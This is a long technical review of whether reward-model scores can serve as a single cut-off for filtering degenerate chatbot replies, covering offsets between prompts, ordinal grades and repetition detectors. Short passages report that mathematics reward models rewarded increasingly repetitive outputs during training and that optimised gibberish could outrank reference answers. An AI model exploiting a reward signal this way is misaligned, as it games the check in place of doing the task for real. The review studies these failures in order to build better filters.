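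What the filter measures depends on the reference. For harmlessness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used variants of "I can't answer that". Scoring a canned reply takes little compute, and on an ordinary question an acceptable answer should score well above it. On a dangerous request, however, a refusal may be the best response, so acceptable replies would only score about the same. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and used the 85th percentile of their scores. That takes a lot of compute for a filter, and it makes the standard depend on how well the chatbot can answer. If the chatbot loops in nine out of ten attempts at a prompt, the reference score will probably be that of a loop, and other loops will pass.

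Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, changed the training instead. They wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum of their scores, which is meaningless if the models have different offsets. They added a small penalty proportional to (score of A + score of B)², which pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero without changing the preferred gap between the scores. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 would move towards 0.75 and −0.75. This makes different reward models comparable but helps a filter less, because the penalty pulls the midpoint towards zero whether both training responses were good answers or both were repetitive loops.

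### Comparing answers to different prompts

Offsets are unconstrained only because annotators compare answers to the same prompt. If an annotator compared an answer about eggs with a poem, the gap between the scores would include c(egg prompt) − c(poem prompt), and a wrong offset would raise the loss. Sun and colleagues argue that there is no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons. They treat the reward model as a single function of an embedding, a list of numbers representing a prompt and response together. They prove that the learned scores approach the true ones, up to an additive constant, as the number of comparisons grows, under assumptions about the smoothness of the true scores and the size of the network.

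A single constant added to every score would not harm a filter, because a developer could move the threshold by the same amount. But the underlying bound is an average over pairs like those in the training data. If each training pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, the bound covers only differences between such responses, and the constant can again vary from prompt to prompt.

Sun and colleagues also prove that comparing responses to different prompts produces more accurate labels on average. Annotators make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in true score, and responses to different prompts tend to differ more. The proof assumes that the distribution of true scores is symmetric and single-peaked, with the same shape for every prompt but possibly a different centre and width, and that accuracy rises with the difference in true score at a decreasing rate. In one of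 their examples, the true scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the average true score also varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of 3, the same formula would give about 84% for cross-prompt pairs.

In experiments with six language models, Sun and colleagues found that reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons did better than those trained on same-prompt ones, especially when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality. However, the annotators were existing reward models with added noise, not people. People might find it hard to say whether a poem is better than instructions for boiling an egg. A reward model can compare them because it scores both, but if it was trained on same-prompt pairs, its offset for each prompt affects the result. Sun and colleagues also measured success by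 selecting the best of 500 responses to each prompt, which offsets can't affect, so they didn't establish whether one threshold would work across prompts.

### How far the argument reaches

The invariance proof doesn't apply to reward models that learn from ratings of single responses. A regression model minimises the squared difference between its score and a person's rating, so adding an arbitrary offset moves the scores away from the ratings and raises the loss. The proof also doesn't cover ordinal models, such as *WildReward* (2026), which predict an ordered category. MILABOT's scorer and the Chai reward models trained on star ratings are outside its scope too.

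For Bradley-Terry models, the proof shows that the loss doesn't determine the offsets, but they could still be small or informative. Consider a simplified reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as topic and repetition. A training pair changes a feature's weight only if the two responses differ in that feature. Both responses to the egg prompt are about cooking, so the weight for cooking stays near its random starting value and adds an arbitrary offset. But only one repeats itself, so repetition gets a negative weight, which applies to every prompt. If all the responses to a prompt are loops, they all get lower scores, as a filter requires. In a real reward model, training also changes the features, so the meaningful and arbitrary parts of an offset are harder to separate.

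A reward model that starts with an absolute scale may not keep it. The reward model whose scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 began as a regression model that predicted helpfulness from 0 to 4. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then trained it on pairs of responses and extrapolated the resulting change in its weights. If these steps shifted or stretched all the scores alike, a developer could adjust the threshold. But the range alone doesn't show whether the steps changed the offset more for some prompts than for others.

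Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much the offsets of trained reward models vary and whether they track quality. The offsets appear to contain some useful information, since Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that subtracting each prompt's average reference score lowered the quality of the responses selected from a mixed pool.

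## The view that a filter needs an absolute scale or separate checks

A developer can also design a filter to avoid offsets instead of measuring them. On the third view, filtering and ranking are different tasks, and preference data doesn't show whether a response is acceptable at all, which is what a filter most needs to determine. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that scores from pairwise training make it hard to set "a trusted acceptance threshold".

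One remedy is to train the reward model on absolute ratings of each response, so that a score means the same thing for every prompt. Such ratings cost money and are noisy, as they were for Llama 2. The other remedy is to leave the reward model unchanged and write a detector for each kind of failure. Simple detectors need no labels, but they catch only failures that someone anticipated.

### Grades in place of a free number

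The ordinal model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives each response a probability for every grade from 1 to 9. Given the prompt and the response, the language model assigns a next-token probability to each digit from 1 to 9, with no added output layer, and the developers rescale these probabilities to sum to one. The score is the average grade, weighted by the rescaled probabilities.

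Training still uses preference pairs. The predicted probability that A beats B is the chance that a grade drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ P(A has grade s) × P(B has a grade below s), summed over s from 1 to 9

Suppose A is equally likely to have grade 7 or 5, and B is equally likely to have grade 6 or 2. Their scores are 6 and 4. A grade of 7 always beats B, and a grade of 5 beats B half the time, so the predicted probability that A wins is 0.75. The loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.29.

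Averaging the distribution also loses information. A response with all its probability on grade 5 and a response with its probability split evenly between grades 1 and 9 both score 5. A filter could therefore use the total probability of the lowest grades instead of the average.

A bounded scale doesn't remove the offsets by itself, because preferences alone don't determine which grade a good answer should get. Suppose the model gives a good answer about eggs a 9 and a looping one a 5, but gives a good poem a 5 and a looping poem a 1. The better response wins both pairs with certainty, so the loss is zero, yet the good poem and the looping answer about eggs have the same score. The offsets can't be as large as in an unbounded model, though, and the digits probably keep some of their ordinary meaning from the language model's earlier training.

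Region Flooding Tuning supplies that information through a second kind of label. Each response is marked good, normal or bad, and each label corresponds to a range of grades: 7 to 9 for good, 4 to 6 for normal and 1 to 3 for bad. In the simplest version, a pair counts as correctly predicted only when both grades fall in the right ranges. For a good response A and a bad response B, the probability becomes:

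P(A has a grade from 7 to 9) × P(B has a grade from 1 to 3)

The good poem with grade 5 now produces a large loss, so training raises its grade. Pairs of bad responses also become useful, because training pushes both grades into the range from 1 to 3 while keeping the preferred response's grade higher. Bradley-Terry training would only widen the gap between the two grades.

In the simple version, once a good response's grade is in the right range, raising it from 7 to 9 doesn't improve the training objective, so training stops widening the gap between good and bad responses. The "flooding" step enlarges the set of grade combinations that count, from a square to a triangle on the grid of possible pairs, so training again pushes good responses towards 9 and bad ones towards 1. Developers can also mix labelled pairs with ordinary preference pairs, so they need fewer quality labels.

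### A test on 200 hand-picked responses

To check whether the grades reflect absolute quality, experts picked 100 high-quality responses and 100 poor ones, based on instruction following, factual accuracy and helpfulness. Three reward models, each with 32 billion parameters, scored all 200: a Bradley-Terry model, an ordinal model trained only on preferences, and an ordinal model with Region Flooding Tuning.

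The ordinal model trained only on preferences generally scored good responses above 5 and bad ones below 5. Region Flooding Tuning moved the good responses' scores to between 7 and 9 and the bad ones' to between 1 and 3, so a threshold of 5 would be well clear of both groups. A Bradley-Terry model has no such midpoint because its scores have no fixed minimum or maximum.

This test is more relevant to filtering than same-prompt benchmarks are, because it involves judging responses one at a time. But it included only 100 good responses, and even if all of them had passed the threshold, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. If 2% of responses are degenerate, a filter with that rate would reject more acceptable responses than degenerate ones.

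The test is also easy, since the experts chose responses from the two ends of the quality range. A real filter handles many clumsy but usable replies, and the test doesn't measure how often these would score below 5. The experts also didn't choose the bad responses for being degenerate, so some may have been fluent replies with factual errors, which a filter against degenerate responses should let through.

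A second test used responses from RewardBench. The developers grouped the grades into the three quality levels and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy when predictions are grouped by confidence. Region Flooding Tuning reduced this error from 10.6% to 5.2% and raised accuracy from 81.0% to 90.9%.

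The same tuning barely affected ranking. The 32-billion-parameter model's average over four reward-model benchmarks fell from 74.2% to 73.9%. A developer who looked only at ranking benchmarks would have seen no reason to add the quality labels, which supports the claim that filtering and ranking are separate tasks.

### Labels from users' reactions

An AI model produced most of the general-domain quality labels for Region Flooding Tuning, with simple manual correction. *WildReward* describes a cheaper source of labels, the messages that users sent after receiving a reply. These messages came from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. A language model sorted them into five levels: explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction.

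In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% were neutral about the reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The developers therefore looked for indirect signs of approval, such as a relevant follow-up question, and dropped the messages that remained neutral. This left about 186,000 replies with labels from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

The reward model was trained by ordinal regression, which replaces the four-level label with three yes-or-no questions: is the label above 1, above 2, and above 3? The score is one plus the sum of the three predicted probabilities, so a reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 scores 2.8. Ordinal regression uses the order of the levels without assuming that they are equally far apart. Training on these labels, like training on ratings of single responses, penalises arbitrary offsets in the scores.

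The scale reproduces errors in its labels, which come from user reactions. Users often complained when a chatbot had correctly refused a request, and the developers corrected 572 of the resulting labels. Without these corrections, the accuracy of the smaller of their two models fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on pairs in which a refusal was the better response. User reactions may also miss the worst failures, because someone who receives gibberish may leave, and a conversation that ends there provides no label.

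*WildReward* also reports a calibration error of 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for an older reward model, ArmoRM. To calculate it, the developers took pairs of responses to the same prompt and subtracted the rejected response's score from the preferred one's. They fitted a sigmoid on half of the pairs to turn this margin into a confidence, then compared confidence with accuracy on the other half. When the confidence is 80%, the model should be right about 80% of the time.

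This calibration error concerns the model's confidence about which of two replies is better, not about whether either is acceptable. If a prompt shifts the scores of all its replies equally, the shift cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so it doesn't affect the calibration error. Stronger evidence for a shared scale is that *WildReward* separated liked from disliked replies to different prompts better than Bradley-Terry models did.

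### Letting annotators reject every response

Choosing the best of several responses doesn't guarantee an acceptable one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes a role-play test with 500 questions and five to ten responses to each. The highest-scoring response was bad for 44% of the questions under a Bradley-Terry model with a margin, and for 41% under an ordinal model with Region Flooding Tuning. For some questions, every response may have been bad, and a filter should then reject them all.

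Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, train a reward model for this decision by giving annotators the option to reject every response. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* had a similar option, but its developers discarded those verdicts. Rho and Lee keep them and fix the score of the "reject all" option at zero. With two responses, the probabilities are:

P(A chosen) = e^(score of A) / (1 + e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

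P(both rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the annotator picks A with probability 0.74, picks B with probability 0.16 and rejects both with probability 0.10. Subtracting 5 from both scores leaves A about 4.5 times as likely to be picked as B, but raises the probability of rejecting both to 0.94. Shifting all scores by a constant therefore changes the predictions, so training can determine the constant from how often annotators reject everything.

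A response that scores zero is equally likely to be accepted or rejected. The standard for acceptance may differ between prompts, because people tolerate small errors in a story that they wouldn't tolerate in a factual answer. Zero therefore means "just good enough for this prompt" rather than a fixed level of quality. This suits a filter well, since it only has to remove responses that don't work for their own prompts.

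The zero point depends on keeping rejections at their natural frequency. Degenerate responses are rare, so a developer may want to add extra examples of them, but Rho and Lee show that this shifts the scores. If annotators reject everything 10% of the time and the developer resamples the data to raise that rate to 50%, every score falls by the same amount, about 2.2, so a developer who knows both rates can add it back.

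### Why more samples need a higher cut-off

A cut-off of zero is reasonable for a single response but too low for the best of many. Every score contains some error, so a system that draws 32 bad responses and keeps the highest-scoring one tends to keep the one whose score is most inflated. Rho and Lee found that 104 unacceptable responses passed a cut-off of zero when the system drew one response per prompt, and 210 passed when it chose the best of 32. Average quality still improved, because on most prompts the extra samples included better responses.

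To correct for this, they look at hard prompts, on which the chatbot almost never produces an acceptable response. They drew 150 responses to each candidate prompt and applied a statistical test, under which a prompt counts as hard if at most one of the 150 scores above zero. Let F(x) be the share of scores on hard prompts that are at or below x. For N samples, the cut-off is the value that satisfies:

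F(cut-off)^N = F(0)

The cut-off is set so that the chance that none of the N responses scores above it equals the chance that a single response doesn't score above zero. This keeps the risk of passing a bad response the same however many responses the system draws.

Suppose 0.5% of responses to hard prompts score above zero. With a cut-off of zero, the chance that at least one response passes is 2% with 4 samples and 15% with 32. To keep that chance at 0.5%, the cut-off must let through only the top 0.125% of scores for 4 samples and the top 0.016% for 32. In Rho and Lee's experiment, the cut-off rose from 0.260 at 4 samples to 0.599 at 16 and 0.748 at 32.

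They built these cut-offs into a system that generates responses in batches and stops when the best one so far passes. With two batches of 16, the number of unacceptable responses that passed fell from 210 to 63. Their counts convert into a filter's measures as follows, with "unacceptable" in place of "degenerate":

| System | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, cut-off of zero | 46% | 5% | 71% |
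| Two batches of 16, raised cut-off | 84% | 34% | 38% |

The higher cut-off nearly doubles the catch rate, but the system also rejects a third of the acceptable responses. That may be worthwhile for a customer-service chatbot that can pass the question to a person, but it would not be for everyday chat, where almost all responses are acceptable. When speed matters more, the system can stop at the first batch whose best response scores above zero. This cut the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds and left both error rates about the same as when choosing the best of 32 responses.

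The experiment is artificial. A very small language model continued film reviews, and a response counted as acceptable if a sentiment classifier rated it positive. Rho and Lee simulated the annotators' choices by adding random noise to the classifier's scores, using the same formula that their reward model assumes. Real annotators won't follow the formula so exactly. The labels also don't concern degeneration, so a response that just repeats the word "wonderful" might well count as acceptable.

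If a chatbot generates a new reply each time the filter rejects one, bad responses get repeated chances to pass. If every response to a prompt is a loop and the filter misses 5% of loops, the chance that one gets through within ten attempts is about 40%. Limiting the number of attempts or raising the cut-off after each rejection would reduce this risk.

### Detectors for particular failures

Some failures, such as empty replies and loops, are easy to find without a reward model. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, measure repetition by counting n-grams, which are sequences of n words or punctuation marks:

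repetition score = 1 − (number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams)

They calculate the score for two-word and three-word sequences and take the larger value. "Boil the egg boil the egg boil the egg" contains eight two-word sequences, three of them distinct, so its two-word score is 1 − 3/8 = 0.63. Its three-word score is 1 − 3/7 = 0.57, so the final score is 0.63. Repeating "Boil the egg" forty times raises the final score to 0.97.

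When Zhang and colleagues trained a chatbot on mathematics, two reward models that scored each step of a solution gave higher and higher rewards as the outputs filled with repetition and the answers got worse. A repetition counter detects this failure however high the reward is.

The counter also misses some degenerate responses. If a 100-word loop follows 900 words with no repeated pair, the score for two-word sequences is only about 0.10. Ordinary long text repeats pairs such as "of the", so a threshold low enough to catch the late loop would reject many good responses. Zhang and colleagues also delete code blocks and formulas before counting, which avoids false alarms on mathematics but misses any loop inside the deleted parts. Gibberish can also pass, since a string of random words may contain no repeated sequence.

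Late loops are easier to catch by checking only the end of the response. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) do this in *HunyuanOCR-1.5* while training a model that reads text from images. An output gets a reward of zero if it ends with a short fragment that repeats more than a set number of times in a row, or if it exceeds a length limit set separately for each task. Both rules could work equally well as filters.

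The end check requires exact repetition, so it can miss a loop that changes slightly in each cycle. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples repeats the line "Sum of the first 9 terms" with a new item number each time. Their n-gram score would still approach 0.78 on such a list, because most of each line is the same. The length rule catches both kinds of loop if they run long enough, but it misses loops that stop early and rejects good answers that are long. A length limit is also easier to set for reading a page, which contains a limited amount of text, than for chat, where a good reply may be one word or several pages.

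A language model used as a judge can detect more kinds of failure than a repetition counter, which would miss incoherent text. In *Reasoning Quality Matters*, Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had three such judges check for empty, repetitive or incoherent text in the output of a search model that had largely lost its ability to write. Each judge classed at least 99.9% of the outputs as degenerate. After retraining, the judges classed 2.8%, 2.8% and 3.9% as degenerate, and the share of repeated four-token sequences fell from 99.4% to 3.3%.

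The judges clearly agree that the first set of outputs was broken and that most of the second set was not. Their agreement on rare failures is less certain. After retraining, the judges' highest and lowest rates differ by 1.1 percentage points, so at least two judges disagreed on 1% or more of the outputs. In everyday chat with a strong model, loops probably affect fewer than 1% of replies, so judges could disagree on more replies than actually contain loops. A judge also takes far more computation than a counter.

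The largest gap in all of these checks is that they miss fluent but irrelevant replies. If a user asks about tax and the chatbot gives clear instructions for boiling an egg, the reply is neither repetitive nor too long. Counters and length rules don't use the prompt, and a judge told to look only for broken text has no reason to reject a well-written reply. Gong and colleagues treat irrelevance as a separate failure. In one of their examples, the model confuses coral reefs with an unrelated business called the Coral Reef Casino. To measure such errors, they gave the judges a different task that included rating how well the text preserved the meaning of the search query.

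These checks are worst at catching off-topic answers, which reward models detect best, as the RewardBench 2 results showed. A developer could therefore use simple rules to catch loops and empty replies, and a reward model to catch irrelevant answers. False alarms would add up, since four checks that each wrongly reject 1% of acceptable responses could together reject almost 4%. The reward model would still need a cut-off that works across topics as different as eggs, tax and poetry.

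## Whether scores can be compared across prompts

The invariance proof shows that Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee a common scale across prompts, but it doesn't show how far trained reward models are from having one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured this with a protocol called Poolwise, which pools responses to many prompts, keeps a fixed share with the highest scores, and averages the human ratings of those it keeps. Because responses to different prompts are ranked together, score offsets between prompts can change which ones are kept and thus the average rating.

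### Selecting the best 30% from a mixed pool

The main test uses HelpSteer, a public dataset in which annotators rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts with four responses each, where each response had been rated by one person. For each reward model, they kept the 454 responses (30%) with the highest scores. A random selection would have an average helpfulness rating of 2.83. Selecting by the ratings themselves gives 3.73, the highest possible average.

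Six open reward models with seven to eight billion parameters selected sets that averaged 3.20 to 3.33, which is 41% to 56% of the way from random to the maximum. Some of that gain comes from ranking the four responses to each prompt correctly, which requires no common scale. To isolate the effect of the offsets, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed them. Two small chatbots wrote twelve reference responses to each prompt, and the mean score of these references was subtracted from the score of every rated response to that prompt. This is called centring, and it leaves the order of the responses to each prompt unchanged. If the offsets were mostly arbitrary, centring should have improved the selection. It made the selection worse for all six models:

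| Reward model | Trained on | Average rating, raw scores | Average rating, centred scores | Selected responses replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 3.27 | 2.94 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 3.24 | 2.98 | 50% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 3.20 | 3.06 | 38% |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | 3.13 | 31% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.31 | 3.25 | 23% |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 3.33 | 3.20 | 28% |

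The losses range from 0.07 to 0.33 points, and the 95% interval for each excludes zero. Each loss equals the share of responses replaced multiplied by the difference in average rating between the old responses and the new ones. For the first Skywork model, centring replaced half of the selected responses. The old ones averaged 3.31 and the new ones 2.65, so the loss was half of the 0.66-point difference, or 0.33 points.

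### Why removing the offsets does harm

Some prompts draw better responses than others. Almost any chatbot can explain how to boil an egg, while a difficult tax question may be too hard for all of them. Suppose two egg answers have ratings of 4 and 3 and scores of 3 and 2, and two tax answers have ratings of 2 and 1 and scores of 1 and 0. Keeping the two highest-scoring answers selects both egg answers, whose average rating is 3.5. If the reference answers have an average score of 2.5 on the egg prompt and 0 on the tax prompt, subtracting these averages gives centred scores of 0.5 and −0.5 for eggs and 1 and 0 for tax. Keeping the two highest centred scores selects the better answer to each prompt, and the average rating falls to 3.

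The same thing happened on HelpSteer. After centring, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 selected responses came from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses, and 28 to 91 more came from the third with the worst-rated responses.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also fitted simple predictors of the rating on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. A predictor with only prompt-level information, which can't tell apart the responses to one prompt, selected sets with average ratings of 3.02 to 3.15. For both Skywork models, it did better than a predictor that used only the centred scores. These models learned from pairs of responses to the same prompt, which doesn't constrain the overall level of a prompt's scores, yet that level was more useful for this selection than the score differences between responses to the same prompt.

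Gentler corrections didn't help either. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tuned how much of the reference mean to subtract, the best amount was zero in every case but one, where it was a tenth. Weighting the reference mean and the centred score separately changed the average rating by between −0.011 and +0.018 points. Centring also lowered the share of selected responses that followed all the instructions in IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, it lowered the quality of the selected summaries for five of the six models, though the drop was clearly more than chance for only four.

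This result counts against scoring every response relative to a reference, as sceptics of thresholds recommend. The mean score of a prompt's reference responses reflects both any arbitrary offset and the prompt's real difficulty, which makes the references worse too. Subtracting this mean removes both. In this test, losing the information about difficulty hurt more than removing the offset helped, but the offset could still be large.

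### Where the remaining shortfall lies

To estimate the possible gain from better offsets, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept each reward model's ranking within every prompt but used the ratings to choose how many responses to take from each prompt. For the first Skywork model, this raised the average from 3.27 to 3.70, just short of the maximum of 3.73. Across the six models, choosing these numbers better could add 0.36 to 0.48 points, while correcting every ranking mistake within prompts could then add only 0.035 to 0.055.

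The scores appear to lose about ten times as much between prompts as within them, but this comparison overstates the difference. The ideal allocation uses the same ratings it is judged by, so it benefits from each annotator's random generosity. It can also hide ranking errors by selecting no responses from prompts where the reward model ranked responses badly. The shortfall is still large enough to rule out the idea that preference training produces a fully shared scale.

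### Teaching a reward model the average for each prompt

If the level of a prompt matters, training on it should help. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with reward models that learned from ratings of four responses to each of 5,239 prompts. The usual squared error for such a group splits into two terms:

loss = error in the differences between responses + (mean score − mean rating)²

Suppose two responses have ratings of 4 and 2, and the model scores them 1 and −1. The difference is right, so the first term is zero, but the mean score is 0 and the mean rating is 3, so the second term is 9. One version of the model trained on both terms. Another used mean ratings shuffled between prompts, and a third left the second term out. Everything else was the same, and each version was trained five times from different random starting points. On 1,123 new prompts, the versions with 1.7 billion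 parameters gave these results:

| Mean ratings used in training | Average rating of the selected 30% | Within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| Shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| None | 3.226 | 76.1% |

The model that learned the correct means selected a set rated 0.118 points higher than the model that learned none, with a 95% interval of 0.072 to 0.160. Its set was rated higher in all five runs. The gain closes about a fifth of the gap to the maximum, 3.808 on these prompts. The model's within-prompt accuracy was slightly lower, however, so a developer who compared the two on a benchmark of same-prompt pairs would pick the worse one for this job. Models with 0.6 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

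A second set of runs included an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on 6,667 preference pairs. The responses it selected averaged 3.04, compared with 3.22 for a model trained on the ratings of the same responses. When each model picked the best of the four responses to each prompt, the two differed by only 0.016 points, which is within the noise. Nearly all of the difference therefore appeared when responses to different prompts were ranked against each other.

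The released Bradley-Terry models did much better than this one, at 3.20 to 3.27. They are larger and were trained on more data, which may have given them a more consistent scale even without ratings. Training on ratings doesn't guarantee an advantage over them. *WildReward* reports an advantage in separating liked from disliked replies, but its test used 948 replies from the same collection of conversations as its training data. On HelpSteer, its model's selection averaged 3.24, no better than the Skywork models', and centring lowered that average by 0.165.

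### How much scores shift between prompts

Another way to look for arbitrary offsets is to compare how much scores and human ratings vary from prompt to prompt. The between-prompt share is the fraction of total variation that comes from differences between prompts. It is near zero if every prompt has the same average, and one if all responses to a prompt get the same score.

On HelpSteer2, a successor to HelpSteer, the human ratings have a between-prompt share of about zero, while the six reward models have shares of 0.34 to 0.64. The reward models scored some prompts well above others even though people saw no consistent difference in quality between prompts. On the original HelpSteer, the shares are 0.45 to 0.65 for eighteen scorers and 0.26 for people. This gap is less certain because noise in the human ratings hides real differences between prompts. Correcting for the noise raises the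 human share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable the annotators were.

If all the between-prompt variation on HelpSteer2 were arbitrary, the filter in the earlier example of offsets would catch 79% of failures at a between-prompt share of 0.34 and 56% at a share of 0.64, down from 91%. The filter would still be useful, but it would miss roughly two to five times as many failures.

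Modrzejewski and Radzikowski identified prompt length as one source of the shifts. They split the single-turn prompts of HelpSteer2 at the median length, and all seventeen scorers scored responses to the longer prompts lower on average, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings of the two halves hardly differed. When they included multi-turn conversations, the gap grew to between 0.21 and 0.73 standard deviations. A fixed threshold would therefore tend to reject acceptable replies more often in long conversations than in short ones.

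They also scored an empty reply to every prompt. An empty reply is equally useless each time, so on an absolute scale its score would barely change. For the three models trained on pairs, its score rose and fell with the average score of the real responses to the same prompt, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.55. For the models trained on ratings, the correlations were 0.37, 0.01 and −0.37. Part of a pair-trained model's offset therefore applies even to a reply with no content, as the sceptics expect. However, a correlation doesn't show how much the score changes, and an empty reply could still score far below every real response.

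These shifts are partly predictable from the prompt. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses from each of five chatbots to each of 4,000 prompts, and averaged the scores from each of three Bradley-Terry reward models. A linear formula using only an embedding of the prompt explained 22% to 59% of the variation in these averages on new prompts. Much of this predictability came from differences between broad categories such as coding and general chat. Within mathematics, the formula explained at most 18% of the variation for two of the three reward models, and often almost none.

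Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they call speculation. Training sets contain many prompts with only a few responses each, so a single scale may be the easiest way to generalise. Alternatively, some responses, such as refusals, may lose their comparisons whatever the prompt, which would give prompts a common reference point. But offsets could be predictable even if the sceptical view is right. For example, they would be very predictable if a reward model gave every coding answer two extra points for no good reason.

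### Moving a threshold to new data

If a filter keeps the top 30% of responses, the share that passes is known in advance. A deployed filter uses a fixed cut-off instead, so the share that passes depends on the scores of the responses it receives. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cut-off that kept 30% of the responses to one half of the HelpSteer prompts. On the other half, the same cut-off kept 26% to 35%, which is tolerable. On HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models and about 32% for the sixth.

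HelpSteer2 has responses from different chatbots, so a higher pass rate could partly reflect better responses. But the share of poor responses among those that passed also rose. With ArmoRM and a cut-off from the first half, 0.4% of the responses that passed had a rating below 2 on the original data, compared with 4.5% on HelpSteer2. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that this share changed by less than five percentage points for four of the six models, but a change of four points is large for a filter for rare failures, which has to work at rates of a few percent or less. The 0.4% figure is also imprecise because it represents one response out of roughly 240. The cut-off should be set again, using labelled examples, whenever the kind of prompt or the chatbot changes.

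### From the best 30% to the broken few

Scores from these reward models have some meaning across prompts, because their per-prompt offsets carry information about quality, and discarding that information does harm. But Poolwise tests whether a score finds good responses, which depends on the top of the scale. A filter against degenerate responses depends on the bottom, since it must find the worst 1 or 2% and pass nearly everything else. A reward model could be poor at comparing a good poem with a good tax answer and still score every response stuck in a loop below both.

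Average ratings are also not very sensitive to how well such a filter works. If 2% of the responses in the HelpSteer pool were degenerate and rated 0, removing all of them would raise the average only from 2.83 to 2.89. That gain is smaller than any of the losses from centring.

Some evidence suggests that blatant failures are easier to compare across prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) had GPT-5 score responses to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Across all ordinary responses, the scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference labels of quality. Adding one deliberately unhelpful response per prompt raised the correlation to 0.82. This result may not carry over to filtering with reward models, because GPT-5 was acting as a judge, not a preference-trained reward model, and unhelpful responses aren't necessarily degenerate. Including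 such responses in a test can also overstate how well a scorer judges ordinary ones, since GPT-5 was no better at telling those apart than before.

A fairly simple experiment would settle the matter for degenerate responses. Researchers would collect several acceptable responses, including short and clumsy ones, to each of a few thousand varied prompts, then add loops, gibberish, empty or truncated replies, and fluent answers to other prompts. For each kind of failure, they would calculate one AUC from pairs of responses to the same prompt and another from pairs drawn from the whole pool. The difference would measure how much the offsets between prompts reduce the AUC. If the two figures were nearly equal, offsets would not be a problem for a single threshold, though it might still fail for other reasons. If the AUC for the whole pool were much lower, the sceptics would be right about filtering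 too. Repeating the test with centred scores would show whether references help to catch broken text, even though they hurt the search for good text.

The experiment should also set a threshold on some kinds of prompt and report the catch rate and false-alarm rate on others. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.3 percentage points takes about 4,200 acceptable responses, ideally each to a different prompt. The labelled responses that De Negri and colleagues collected already provide much of the material needed to study loops. Scoring them with a few reward models would take little computation and would give the first direct estimate of how much offsets worsen a filter's performance.

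## Which degenerate responses score low, and which acceptable ones do too

Existing studies cover parts of that experiment. They provide good evidence on fluent replies to the wrong prompt, some on gibberish and one-word replies, and almost none on repetition loops. Several also found that some acceptable responses score near the bottom of the scale, which limits how high a developer can set a threshold.

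### Gibberish, loops and empty replies

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that random token strings averaged −3.42 on a leading reward model, compared with +17.48 for reference answers. However, gibberish optimised against the score could outrank the reference answers.

None of the studies in this section measures how repetition loops score. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It alters the prompts and responses of RewardBench in 28 ways, one of which appends five short, empty phrases in a row, such as "and true is true", to both responses in a pair. This tests whether the better response still scores higher, not whether repetition lowers a score. Loops may not score low, because some mathematics reward models gave higher scores to solutions as they became more repetitive. Until someone scores a large set of loops,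 a repetition counter is the safer tool.

Empty replies probably score low, as Pant observed, but these studies don't measure how much lower an empty reply scores than a weak but usable one. The gap matters little, because a length check finds every empty reply.

### Fluent replies to the wrong prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski created off-topic replies by pairing existing responses with different prompts. They took the responses to the 519 prompts in HelpSteer2's validation set and scored each one with its original prompt and with four others drawn at random. They also scored it with three related prompts, written by a language model, that asked for something else. Because the response stays the same, its fluency can't explain a change in score.

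They measured the average drop in standard deviations of the scores under the original prompts. That standard deviation is calculated across all prompts, so it includes the offsets between them, and the drop is a rough guide to how well one threshold would work across prompts. The last two columns below show the catch rate each drop implies at a 5% false-alarm rate, assuming that the scores of matched and mismatched responses are normally distributed with equal spread.

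| Reward model | Drop, random prompt | Drop, related prompt | Estimated catch rate, random | Estimated catch rate, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 2.16 | 94% | 70% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 2.55 | 97% | 82% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.09 | 1.08 | 29% | 29% |
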